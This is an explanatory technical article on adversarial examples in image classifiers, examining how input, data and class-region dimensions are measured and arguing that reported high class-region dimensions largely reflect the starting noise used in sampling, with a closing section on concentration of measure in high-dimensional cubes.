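# The curse of dimensionality as an obstacle to robustness in deep networks

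## Adversarial examples and three meanings of dimension

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cat" or "truck", to a picture. Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks, which compute the label through many steps of simple arithmetic. These steps use millions of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes on labelled examples. The networks label ordinary photographs well, but someone who knows how a network computes its answer can usually make it mislabel a photograph by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, trace the discovery to a 2014 paper by Szegedy and colleagues and say that the field still has no agreed explanation for it. One family of explanations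 attributes adversarial examples to dimension. An image is a list of thousands of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, whose geometry is very different from that of three-dimensional space.

The standard test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Researchers scale each number to lie between 0 and 1, so every possible image is a point in a cube with 3,072 axes, and most points in that cube look like television static.

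Given an image $x$, the network computes a probability $p(c \mid x)$ for each of the ten classes $c$. These probabilities add up to 1, and the network labels the image with the most probable class. Its confidence in a class is $p(c \mid x)$, which may not match how often the network is right. Salvatore and colleagues report that ordinary networks often assign 95% or more confidence to their answer for a CIFAR-10 test image, while networks trained to resist attack assign only 60 to 70% to their correct answers.

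### How small is a small change?

An attack starts from an image $x$ with correct label $c^*$ and looks for a perturbation $\delta$, a list of 3,072 small changes, that meets two conditions. The network must give $x + \delta$ a label other than $c^*$, and the size of $\delta$ must stay within a fixed budget $\epsilon$. This attack is untargeted, since any wrong label will do. A targeted attack is harder because it must produce one particular wrong label, such as "truck" for an image of a dog. Neither kind of attack requires the network to be confident in the wrong label. If the network labels the dog image "truck" with 40% confidence and gives every other class less, the attack has succeeded, although the image is still some way from those the network labels "truck" with 90% confidence.

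Attackers usually find such perturbations with projected gradient descent rather than by guessing. The method uses the network's loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker computes how the loss responds to a tiny change in each of the 3,072 values, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that has exceeded the budget, and repeats. In a targeted attack, the steps instead raise the probability of the class the attacker has chosen. This method is called a white-box attack because it requires full access to the network. Black-box attacks use only the network's outputs.

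The size of a perturbation depends on how one measures it. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square all the changes, add them up and take the square root. Mean squared error per pixel uses the same sum of squares but divides it by the number of values, so that images of different sizes can be compared. (Strictly this is an average per colour value, three to a pixel.)

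On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is an L-infinity norm of 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move every value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. If the attacker spends the full allowance on all 3,072 values, the L2 length of the perturbation is

$$\sqrt{3072} \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 55.4 \times 0.0314 \approx 1.74,$$

and no perturbation within the budget can be longer than that.

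If two images are pure noise, with every value drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the squared difference between corresponding values averages 1/6. Over 3,072 values, the squared distance averages 3,072/6 = 512, so the two images lie about 22.6 apart, thirteen times the length of the longest permitted perturbation. The mean squared error is about 0.001 for that perturbation and 0.167 for the two noise images. Photographs usually lie somewhat closer together than noise images, but the attacker still moves an image only a short way across the space.

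The conversion works in only one direction. With an L2 budget of 1.74, an attacker could also switch three values from 0 to 1 and change nothing else, since the square root of 3 is about 1.73, but this change would exceed the L-infinity budget. A network that withstands attacks under one norm may therefore fail under the other, so a robustness figure means little without both the norm and the budget.

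### Robust accuracy and the current record

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Researchers can't check every perturbation, so they run the strongest attacks they have and count the images that the network still labels correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might make the network mislabel some of those images.

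The choice of attacks therefore matters a great deal. The common choice is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) lists them as two variants of projected gradient descent with different loss functions, a targeted attack named FAB, and a black-box attack named Square. It found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all networks without a defence to below 10% accuracy. It also cites a complaint that AutoAttack's perturbations can alter images enough to be easy to detect, so a perturbation within the budget may still be visible.

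To make results comparable, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that scores defended networks with AutoAttack. To be accepted, a network must in general have usable gradients, must always give the same output for the same input, and must not solve an optimization problem while it classifies. The researchers argue that defences breaking these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder to run without making the network much more robust. They also welcome attacks tailored to a particular defence, and the leaderboard shows the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. For one network, adding adversarial images made on a related network lowered the accuracy from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20%.

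Most of the leaderboard's entries come from adversarial training. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic form of this method, which repeatedly attacks the network as it learns and adds the resulting adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. Madry and colleagues established the method in a 2018 paper, and their network has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

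As of 2 April 2026, the best figure on RobustBench for that setting was 73.71%, from a very large network that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024. They trained it on 300 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images, and it labels 93.68% of unaltered test images correctly. In June, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the network in first place. In July, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 robust networks in the same ranking, none newer than 2024. Progress on this number seems to have been slow lately.

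Some sources report higher figures. Bunzel ranks MeanSparse, a modified version of the same network, first at 75.28%, but that is its score under AutoAttack alone, and a further attack lowered it to 73.10%. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), a September preprint, reports 76.63% for a randomized defence under a version of AutoAttack designed for such defences. RobustBench does not accept randomized networks, so this result does not qualify for its list.

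The network at the bottom of the leaderboard is an ordinary one, trained without any defence. It labels 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly, but its accuracy under attack is 0.0%. For almost every photograph it gets right, changing each colour value by at most eight steps can produce an image it gets wrong.

That result covers only untargeted attacks. It shows that every photograph lies close to the edge of its own class, which would be true even if each class bordered only one or two others. Salvatore and colleagues set out to explain the stronger effect seen in ordinary networks, where a tiny change can move almost any image into almost any class, so that a dog lies close to "truck" and "airplane" as well as to "cat". A badly placed boundary between dogs and cats would not explain this, because the cause has to put all ten classes close to nearly every image.

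### Input, data and class region

The American mathematician Richard Bellman coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" in the 1950s while working on dynamic programming, a method that finds the best sequence of decisions by tabulating the value of every state a system could be in. As variables are added, the table quickly becomes too large to be practical. With ten settings per variable, two variables give 100 states, ten give ten billion, and 3,072 give a 1 followed by 3,072 zeros. Learning from examples has the same problem, because the number of samples needed to cover a space at a fixed spacing grows exponentially with its dimension.

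Bellman's curse is about a shortage of samples, and a version of it appears in work on robustness. Xiong and colleagues, who surveyed 77 papers on training data and adversarial robustness, conclude that a robust network needs more training samples than an accurate one, and that the need grows with the dimension of the input. This growth can be much milder than Bellman's. Salvatore and colleagues cite a result by Schmidt and colleagues for a simple model with Gaussian data, in which the lower bound on the extra samples grows with the square root of the dimension. But Salvatore and colleagues use "curse of dimensionality" mainly to mean that a set that extends in enough directions comes close to every point.

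Networks can learn to label ordinary photographs from 50,000 examples, so they must avoid the full curse of dimensionality. The standard explanation is that photographs of cats occupy very little of the cube. If you photograph a rigid toy cat while turning it on a stand and dimming a lamp, all 3,072 values change, but only two things vary, so the photographs form a two-dimensional surface inside the cube. Real cats vary in more ways than that, but in far fewer than 3,072.

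Papers have blamed adversarial examples on three different kinds of dimension. The input dimension is the number of values in an image. The data dimension is the number of independent directions in which natural images of a class vary. The third is the dimension of the class region, the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with confidence above a threshold, which Salvatore and colleagues put at 90%. They call this set a perceptual manifold. For the class "cat", it includes static that no person would call a cat.

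The input dimension and the data dimension do not determine the extent of the region a network assigns to a class. A thread hanging in a room may help to distinguish these three concepts. The room, which stands for the input space, has three dimensions, and the thread, which stands for the data, has one. Suppose someone must label every point in the room "thread" or "not thread", but only has to be correct on the thread itself. They could apply the label "thread" to a narrow sleeve around the thread or to the entire half of the room that contains it.

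Even the thinnest sleeve is mathematically three-dimensional, because one can move a little way in any direction without leaving it. Likewise, if the confidence at some point in a class region is above 90%, it stays above 90% for all small enough changes, so the region has the full 3,072 dimensions whatever its shape. Any smaller number must be an effective dimension, an estimate of how many directions the set extends in appreciably. Salvatore and colleagues use two such estimates. The participation ratio reflects how evenly the variance of a set of samples spreads over directions, and the two-nearest-neighbour estimate uses the ratio of each sample's distances to its two closest neighbours.

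The table below gives their figures for the CIFAR-10 class "cat". CLIP, in the third row, is a model trained to match images with captions. It has no fixed list of classes, so its class region is the set of inputs whose match with the caption "a photo of a cat" exceeds a high threshold.

| Set | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All possible inputs | 3,072 (exact input dimension) | 3,072 (exact input dimension) |
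| Natural images of cats | 10 | 21 |
| CLIP's class region for "a photo of a cat" | 2,650 | at least 412 |
| Ordinary network's class region for "cat" | about 3,060 | at least 500 |

The two estimates disagree widely for the class regions, partly because of Bellman's curse. An accurate two-nearest-neighbour estimate needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension, and with too few samples it comes out too low, which is why it is given as "at least". But by both estimates, the class region extends in many more directions than the set of cat images does.

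Proofs that every classifier must be vulnerable depend on the input dimension or the data dimension. They use concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces nearly all points lie close to any set that fills half the space. A related argument depends on the gap between the input and data dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues defend an explanation based on the dimension of the class region, which a different training method can lower even when the images stay the same.

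## How the dimension of a network's class region is measured

In symbols, the class region that Salvatore and colleagues use for a class $c$ is

$$\{\,x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > p_0\,\},$$

where $D$ is the input dimension and $p_0$ is the confidence threshold, 0.9 on CIFAR-10. Networks trained to resist attack are usually less confident than that even when they are right, so a typical photograph of a cat lies outside such a network's own region for "cat". For an ordinary network, it lies inside.

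The strict dimension of such a region is always $D$, so it can't distinguish one network from another. Counting the dimensions of the smallest flat subspace that contains the set doesn't help either. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) point out in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* that moving a single point slightly can change that count. For example, a flat sheet of paper fits in two dimensions, but the sheet plus one grain of dust above it needs three.

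That leaves effective dimensions. The work on class regions uses three estimators, and they can give very different answers for the same set.

### The participation ratio

The participation ratio (PR) starts from a collection of $N$ samples. Their covariance matrix has $D$ eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$, which are the variances of the samples along $D$ perpendicular directions. The first direction is the one in which the samples vary most, the next is the one in which they vary most among the directions perpendicular to it, and so on. The PR is

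$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

If the samples have variance 1 in two directions and 0 in all the others, the participation ratio (PR) is $2^2/2 = 2$. If a third direction has variance 0.01, the PR rises only to about 2.02, while the number of directions with nonzero variance rises to 3. With variances of 9 and 1, the PR is $10^2/82 \approx 1.2$, because one direction accounts for most of the spread. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, call the PR a soft count for this reason. They add that if a data set has a PR of 20, for example, the 20 directions with the most variance typically account for 70 to 80% of the total.

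The PR does not depend on the size of the set. Shrinking a set to a thousandth of its width shrinks every eigenvalue by the same factor, which cancels in the PR. If every pixel value of one photograph varies independently by a millionth, the resulting set of images has a PR of 3,072, the same as the whole cube. The PR also does not distinguish a curved set from a thick one. A circle is a one-dimensional curve, but its PR is 2 because samples from it vary equally in two directions. A curve that bends through a thousand directions can have a PR near a thousand.

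Too few samples make the PR come out too low. Three points always lie in a plane, so three samples can't give a PR above 2, whatever set they come from. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the size of this error. When the samples include every coordinate, as they do for images, the rule reduces to

$$\frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{true}}}.$$

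The rule assumes that all three numbers are large and that the samples lie at roughly equal distances from their mean. Both conditions hold well for images of pure static.

### Two nearest neighbours

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues introduced the two-nearest-neighbour estimate (2NN) in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2017). For each sample, 2NN uses the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$, where $r_1$ is the distance to the sample's nearest neighbour and $r_2$ is the distance to its second nearest.

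To see why this ratio carries information about dimension, suppose the samples are spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional set. The volume of a ball in that set grows as its radius to the power $d$. Once we know that the second neighbour lies at distance $r_2$, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. The chance that it lies within $r_2/m$ of the centre is therefore $(1/m)^d$, so

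$$\Pr(\mu > m) = m^{-d}.$$

Half of the samples should then have a ratio above $2^{1/d}$. This median is 2 on a line, about 1.41 on a surface, 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0002 in 3,000. To estimate $d$, one sorts the ratios, estimates the cumulative probability at each ratio $\mu$ as its rank divided by $N$, and plots $-\log(1 - \text{rank}/N)$ against $\log \mu$. The points should fall on a straight line through the origin, and its slope is the estimate of $d$.

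Facco and colleagues tested the method on datasets of known dimension. With 2,500 points, the estimate was 14.09 for a 14-dimensional cube and 2.01 for a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space, so the curvature did not distort the estimate. For a 20-dimensional dataset with many points far from the rest, the estimate was only 6.05. It rose to 22.16 when they discarded the 10% of samples with the largest ratios.

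The derivation needs the samples to be about equally dense out to the second neighbour, which is hard to achieve in high dimensions. Halving the typical distance between neighbours in $d$ dimensions takes $2^d$ times as many samples, which is about a thousand times as many in ten dimensions and about $10^{150}$ times as many in 500. A million samples from a region with thousands of dimensions are so sparse that even nearest neighbours lie almost as far apart as any other pair. The edges of the region then distort the ratios, which pushes the estimate down, according to Salvatore and colleagues. In their data, the 2NN estimate for class regions grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples and hasn't levelled off at a million. Their figure of "at least 500" for an ordinary network is the value at a million samples, so it gives little indication of how high the estimate would go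 with more.

More samples can also make the estimate less useful. Facco and colleagues took a flat plane and added very faint noise in 20 other directions. The estimate was 2 with about 1,000 samples, but it rose with many more because neighbours were then close enough together for the noise to affect the ratios. A 2NN estimate therefore describes a set at one scale, which depends on the number of samples.

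### Cutting planes

The PR and 2NN describe a cloud of samples, and neither depends on the cloud's position in the cube. Fort and colleagues instead measure a region from the outside, starting at a photograph from another class.

The method generalizes a fact about when flat shapes intersect. In three dimensions, a random infinite line and a random infinite plane almost always meet, while two random lines almost always miss. In $D$ dimensions, flat subspaces of dimensions $a$ and $b$ generally meet when $a + b \geq D$. If $b$ is unknown, one can find it by trying random subspaces of increasing dimension $a$. The smallest $a$ at which they reliably meet the target is $D - b$, the target's codimension.

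To apply this to a network, Fort and colleagues take a training photograph $X_0$ and choose $d$ random perpendicular directions, which they collect as the rows of a matrix $M$. Every image in the resulting slice has the form

$$X = X_0 + \theta M,$$

where $\theta$ is a list of $d$ adjustable numbers. With $d = 1$, all one can do is add more or less of a single fixed pattern of static to the photograph. With $d = 3{,}072$, one can reach any image. They adjust $\theta$ by gradient steps to make the network as confident as possible in a target class, and they repeat this with ten random slices for each $d$. Then they fit a curve to the confidences and find the slice dimension $d^*$ at which it crosses a threshold, usually 50%. The effective dimension of the class region is $D - d^*$.

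A class region is neither flat nor infinite, so this last step needs a justification. Fort and colleagues get one from the Gaussian width of a set $S$, which is

$$w(S) = \mathbb{E}_g \max_{x \in S}\, g \cdot x,$$

where $g$ is a random vector whose $D$ entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Roughly speaking, the width measures how far the set extends in a typical direction. They apply it to the region's shadow on a unit sphere around $X_0$, that is, to the set of directions in which the region lies as seen from the photograph. A theorem that Yehoram Gordon proved in 1988 then limits how often random slices can hit. If $w(S)$ is smaller than $\sqrt{D-d}$, a random $d$-dimensional slice through $X_0$ satisfies

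$$\Pr(\text{miss}) \geq 1 - \tfrac{7}{2}\, e^{-\left(\sqrt{D-d}\, -\, w(S)\right)^2/18}.$$

When $\sqrt{D-d}$ is well above $w(S)$, the slice almost certainly misses $S$. Once $D - d$ falls to $w(S)^2$, a miss is no longer guaranteed and the slice may hit $S$. Fort and colleagues therefore define the effective dimension as $w(S)^2$. For an infinite flat subspace of $n$ dimensions, this gives $n$, which matches its ordinary dimension.

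Unlike the PR, the cutting-plane dimension depends on a region's size relative to its distance from where the search begins. Samples from a solid ball vary equally in every direction, so its PR is $D$ however small it is. If the ball has radius $r$ and its centre is a distance $R$ from the photograph, the definition above gives a cutting-plane dimension of about $D(r/R)^2$. In the CIFAR-10 cube, this is 768 for a ball whose radius is half the distance to its centre, and only about 31 for one whose radius is a tenth of that distance.

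Fort and colleagues report that the ten class regions of a small, accurate CIFAR-10 network all have effective dimensions above 3,000. This means that adding fewer than 72 fixed, random patterns of static to a photograph, in the right amounts, is usually enough to make the network give a chosen class at least 50% confidence. The dimensions also depend on what the network has learned. They fell when the researchers trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, so that it could only memorize its examples.

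If the gradient steps miss an image that exists in a slice, the method underestimates the dimension, so the figures are conservative in that respect. But Fort and colleagues define their regions over all lists of $D$ numbers, including those with values outside the range 0 to 1. A search may therefore end at a point that isn't a valid image or is far from the photograph. The method measures how few directions an attacker needs, but not how far the attacker must move the image.

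### Climbing from noise

To compute a PR or a 2NN, one needs samples from the class region. Drawing random images and keeping those that pass the threshold is hopeless if the region takes up a tiny part of the cube. Salvatore and colleagues use gradients to find samples instead:

1. Draw a starting image of pure static, with each of the $D$ values uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Compute how the logarithm of $p(c \mid x)$ responds to a small change in each value.
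3. Move the image a small step in the direction that raises this logarithm fastest.
4. Reset any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.
5. If the confidence now exceeds the threshold, stop and keep the image. Otherwise go back to step 2, up to a maximum number of rounds.

This method is close to projected gradient descent, the standard attack, except that the image starts as random noise and may move any distance. Salvatore and colleagues used it to collect up to a million images for each class region. For CLIP, they often had to use an optimizer that adapts its step size, and for some of the more robust networks they had to add noise or momentum.

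Each climb ends as soon as the image crosses the threshold, so the samples all lie just inside the edge of the region, on whichever part the climb from static reaches first. You can learn a lot about that part of the edge from these samples, but nothing about the interior. The procedure therefore doesn't sample the region evenly, although Salvatore and colleagues describe it as random sampling.

### Dimensions of ordinary networks and CLIP

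An ordinary CIFAR-10 network has a PR of about 3,060, and Salvatore and colleagues found a similar result with the larger images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks usually receive these photographs as 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. They studied a ResNet-50, a standard network trained without a defence, and lowered the threshold to 0.8. Across nine classes, the PR of its regions was over 130,000. They didn't compute a 2NN because it required too much computation.

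For CLIP, the class region consists of images whose cosine similarity to a caption is at least 0.6. Cosine similarity measures how well an image matches a caption, and is the cosine of the angle between CLIP's internal vectors for the two. Photographs that match a vague caption such as "an image of a cat" typically score only about 0.3, and white noise scores about 0.25. The threshold is meant to guarantee a strong match, but it is so high that the region probably contains few or none of the photographs the caption describes.

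At full resolution, CLIP's regions for captions such as "a photo of a bedroom" have a PR above 135,000 and a 2NN of at least 3,450. Real photographs of the same scenes have a PR of about 20 and a 2NN of about 45. Salvatore and colleagues tried a caption of random letters, "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg", and could not distinguish the dimensions of its region from those of the real captions' regions. The images they sampled look like static for every caption.

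They take this as a sign that CLIP assigns enormous numbers of meaningless images to every caption, and they may well be right. But a gibberish caption would give the same result if the sampling procedure returned about 135,000 for any reachable target, whatever the shape of the region. The control shows that the figure doesn't depend on the caption's meaning, but not whether it comes from CLIP or from the way the samples were made.

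Estimates for natural images also disagree. On CIFAR-10, Salvatore and colleagues put the PR of a class of photographs at about 10. For the same classes, Fort and colleagues report that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance, that the PR is 260, and that the effective dimension based on Gaussian width is 4.5. The first two of these can't both be right under the usual formula for PR. If 98 directions hold 90% of the variance, the sum of their squared eigenvalues is smallest when they share that variance equally, so the PR is at most $98/0.81 \approx 121$. The 260 must come from some other calculation. All of these estimates are far below 3,000, so the gap between photographs and class regions remains whichever is right.

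### How much of the dimension comes from the starting noise

If the class region lay very close to every image of static, each climb would end after a very short step. The final images would be almost the same as the starting images, so they would vary like uniform noise, equally in all $D$ directions. The measured PR would then be close to $D$ even if the steps themselves followed some simple pattern.

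The sampling rule of Chun and colleagues gives the PR that pure noise would have. Its true PR is $D$, so with $N$ samples the measured value should be

$$\text{PR}_{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{D}{1 + D/N}.$$

Salvatore and colleagues report a full sample size of one million. The formula then gives $3{,}072/1.003072 \approx 3{,}063$ for CIFAR-10 and $150{,}528/1.150528 \approx 130{,}800$ for ImageNet. These two values do not appear in the paper, but they almost exactly match those it reports for ordinary networks.

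A similar but rougher calculation works for 2NN. The squared distances from one CIFAR-sized noise image to the others average 512, with a standard deviation of about 10. Among a million such images, the nearest should be at a squared distance of about 464 and the second nearest at about 2 more. When the ratio between the two distances is that close to 1, the 2NN estimate is roughly 470. At ImageNet resolution, the same reasoning gives roughly 3,500.

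| Class region | Estimator | Reported value | Calculated for a million images of pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | PR | about 3,060 | 3,063 |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 2NN | at least 500 | roughly 470 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network | PR | over 130,000 | 130,800 |
| CLIP, full resolution | PR | over 135,000 | 130,800 |
| CLIP, full resolution | 2NN | at least 3,450 | roughly 3,500 |
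| CLIP, 32 × 32 images of "cat" | PR | 2,650 | 3,063 |
| CLIP, 32 × 32 images of "cat" | 2NN | at least 412 | roughly 470 |

CLIP's PR at full resolution is too high for the sample size indicated in the paper's captions. A million independent samples from any set should not give a PR above about 130,800 in this space, and reaching 135,000 would take at least 1.3 million. The sample may have been larger than the captions indicate. CLIP's PRs for small images are clearly below those of noise, so the climbs changed the spread of those images to some extent.

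The calculation also explains why the measured dimension is about 12 short of 3,072. About nine of the missing 12 come from the limited number of samples, and the rest is within the rounding of "about 3,060", so the shortfall isn't evidence that the region fails to extend in 12 directions. Chun and colleagues have built an estimator that corrects for the number of samples, but it would bring both the region and pure noise very close to 3,072, so one still couldn't tell them apart.

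Other measurements in the paper suggest that the samples stay close to where they started. Salvatore and colleagues report that for ordinary networks the eigenvalues cluster in a narrow peak around 0.1, close to the variance of uniform noise, which is 1/12, or about 0.083, in every direction. They also find that the samples have the flat frequency spectrum of white noise. The most direct evidence is that, for the regions with the highest dimensions, the squared distance each image moved falls towards zero, compared with 512 between two noise images.

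Noise can hide the structure of the climbs almost completely. Suppose every climb on CIFAR-10 moved the image only within the same ten directions, by an average squared distance of 1. The network's structure would be very simple, because ten patterns of static would be enough to reach the class from anywhere. The noise contributes a variance of 1/12 in each of 3,072 directions, and the climbs add 0.1 in ten of them. The PR is then about 3,058 before any sampling error, barely below the 3,072 that the noise would give alone. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes the same bias in measurements on language models. Noise that is equal in all directions adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, which pulls the PR up towards the full dimension, while having too few samples pulls it down.

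If this account is right, changing the starting images should change the estimate. An unreviewed blog post reports a test in which climbs from images of a single uniform colour gave a PR of about 3 and a 2NN of about 13. The result is informal and deserves some caution, but the PR is what one would expect. A uniform colour is fixed by three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the starting images have a PR of 3, and short climbs would leave it nearly unchanged. The post's author offers the figure as evidence that the estimate depends on how one makes the samples, and doesn't believe that the class region is three-dimensional.

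By the same logic, short climbs that start from CIFAR-10 photographs should give a PR near the photographs' own value of about 10. Salvatore and colleagues ran climbs from photographs, but they used them to measure distance and reported no dimension for them. Calculating that dimension would be an easy check, and so would reporting the PR of the starting noise next to every figure for a class region.

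The samples are still valid. The network assigns each one to the class with more than 90% confidence, and together they spread in nearly all 3,072 directions. So the region does extend that widely, and the uniform colours only show that part of it doesn't. But a PR of 3,060 adds almost nothing to the fact that the climbs were short. It doesn't show whether the region is thick or consists of thin threads that pass close to everything. The starting noise explains much less of the result for networks whose samples travel far from the static, as they do for the most robust ones.

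The shortness of the climbs is informative even without an estimate of dimension. A very small change to almost any image of static is enough to make an ordinary network more than 90% confident that the image shows a cat, and another small change does the same for a truck. The network could have given no class much confidence until the image had changed a great deal. The climbs from photographs were slightly shorter still. The cutting-plane results of Fort and colleagues, which don't start from noise, add some support by showing that a few dozen random directions are enough to get from a photograph to a class it doesn't belong to.

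## Volume and distance near a set in high-dimensional space

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a set can occupy almost none of the volume and still lie close to most points. This follows from geometry alone. An ordinary network's region for "cat" may therefore fill only a small part of the cube, even if a small change carries almost any image of static into it. The examples below use the CIFAR-10 cube, with $D = 3{,}072$, and measure distance with the L2 norm unless otherwise stated.

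### Most of the volume lies near the surface

The volume of a ball in $D$ dimensions is proportional to its radius to the power $D$. Removing an outer layer whose thickness is 1% of the radius therefore leaves a fraction $0.99^D$ of the volume. This fraction is 97% in three dimensions but only about $4 \times 10^{-14}$ in 3,072 dimensions, where practically all of the volume is in the outer layer.

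Most of the cube's volume is also close to its surface. A point lies more than 0.001 from every face only if all 3,072 of its values are between 0.001 and 0.999, which has a probability of $0.998^{3072}$, or about 0.2%. The other 99.8% of images of static have at least one colour value within 0.001 of 0 or 1.

The same arithmetic makes a set's volume grow quickly as the set expands. The expansion of a set $A$ by a distance $r$, written $A_r$, contains every point within $r$ of some point of $A$. In 3,072 dimensions, expanding a ball by 1% of its radius multiplies its volume by $1.01^{3072}$, or about 19 trillion.

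But a ball of radius 1 in this space has a volume of about $10^{-3466}$, so even a set with 19 trillion times that volume fills almost none of the cube. The important quantity is how far a set must expand before it covers a noticeable share of the cube. Suppose the set is a single mid-grey image, with every value equal to 0.5. Its squared distance to a random image is a sum of 3,072 terms that average 1/12 each. The sum averages 256, with a standard deviation of only about 4, so nearly all random images lie about 16 from mid-grey. A ball of radius 15.5 around mid-grey contains less than 0.01% of the cube, and a ball of radius 16.5 contains more than 99.99%.

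### Cutting the cube in half

Larger sets reach most of the cube much sooner. Cut the cube through its centre with the plane on which the coordinates add up to $D/2$. (A "plane" here has $D - 1$ dimensions.) The plane separates images whose average value is below 0.5 from those whose average is above it. The distance from an image $x$ to the plane is

$$\frac{|x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_D - D/2|}{\sqrt{D}}.$$

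For an image of static, each value has a variance of 1/12, so the sum has a variance of $D/12$. Dividing the sum by $\sqrt{D}$ brings the variance back to 1/12, so the signed distance to the plane has a standard deviation of about 0.29 whatever $D$ is. A distance of 1 is about 3.5 standard deviations, and since the sum is very nearly normal, about 99.95% of the cube lies within 1 of the plane.

Two random images, by contrast, are about 22.6 apart. This distance combines small differences in 3,072 perpendicular directions, whereas the distance to the plane depends on only one direction. Random images have a standard deviation of 0.29 in every direction, so most of the cube also lies close to any other plane through the centre.

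Moving an image straight towards the plane by a distance of 1 changes each of its values by $1/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.018$, less than five of the 255 steps in an image file. The usual attack budget of 8/255 allows a move of 1.74 in this direction, or six standard deviations. Fewer than one in a hundred million images of static are too far from the plane to cross it within that budget.

In *The concentration of measure phenomenon*, Ledoux traces this observation to Émile Borel in 1914. Borel's version is a geometric form of the law of large numbers. For any fixed fraction of $\sqrt{D}$, the share of the cube's volume within that distance of the plane tends to 1 as the dimension $D$ grows.

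### Concentration of measure

No set with half the cube's volume can leave much of the cube far away, even if its boundary isn't flat like the half-cube's. This follows from isoperimetric inequalities. The classical one is that a ball has the smallest surface area of all shapes with a given volume. Expanding a set by a very small distance $r$ adds a layer whose volume is about $r$ times the surface area, so a set with little surface area grows slowly at first.

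Paul Lévy showed that caps have the smallest boundary of any sets of their size on the surface of a sphere. *Optimal constants in concentration inequalities on the sphere and in the Gauss space* (2024) calls his inequality one of the most useful tools for studying high-dimensional phenomena. It implies that a set covering half of a sphere grows at least as much as a hemisphere when both are expanded by the same distance. On a globe, expanding the northern hemisphere southwards by 5% of the radius raises its share of the surface from 50% to 52.5%. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the same expansion raises the share to at least 98.6%, according to a bound that *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) takes from a 1986 book by Milman and Schechtman.

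Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. To express it as a number, they use the concentration function, which for the cube is

$$\alpha(r) = \sup\,\{\,1 - \text{vol}(A_r) : \text{vol}(A) \geq 1/2\,\}.$$

Here "vol" is the share of the cube's volume, and "sup" means the largest value over all possible sets $A$, or the limit that the values approach. So $\alpha(r)$ is the largest share of the cube that can lie farther than $r$ from a set filling half of it. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, give the bound

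$$\alpha(r) \leq e^{-\pi r^2}$$

and credit it to a book by Ledoux. At most 4.3% of the cube can lie farther than 1 from such a set, and at most about four millionths can lie farther than 2. The dimension does not appear in the formula. The cube itself keeps growing, though, since its longest diagonal is $\sqrt{D}$, so a distance of 1 becomes smaller and smaller relative to the cube.

The proof that Shafahi and colleagues give takes a detour through the normal distribution:

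1. Draw $D$ independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and treat them as one point. In this Gaussian space, the sets that grow most slowly for their probability are half-spaces, which lie on one side of a flat plane. If a set has probability $\Phi(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, its expansion by $s$ has probability at least $\Phi(a + s)$.
2. Replace each of the $D$ numbers $z$ by $\Phi(z)$. The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so this map turns the Gaussian space into the cube and turns probability into volume.
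3. The slope of $\Phi$ is never more than $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.4$. Two points at a distance of $\sqrt{2\pi}\, r$ in the Gaussian space therefore end up at most $r$ apart in the cube.
4. So expanding a set by $r$ in the cube covers at least as much as expanding the matching Gaussian set by $\sqrt{2\pi}\, r$. If the set has volume $\Phi(a)$, then
$$\text{vol}(A_r) \geq \Phi\!\left(a + \sqrt{2\pi}\, r\right).$$

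A set with half the volume has $a = 0$, and the formula then guarantees 99.4% coverage at a distance of 1. The half-cube of darker images does better, with 99.97%. (In their simplified version of this bound, Shafahi and colleagues print $2\pi$ in the exponent where the proof gives $\pi$. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct the same slip in the theorem that follows from it.)

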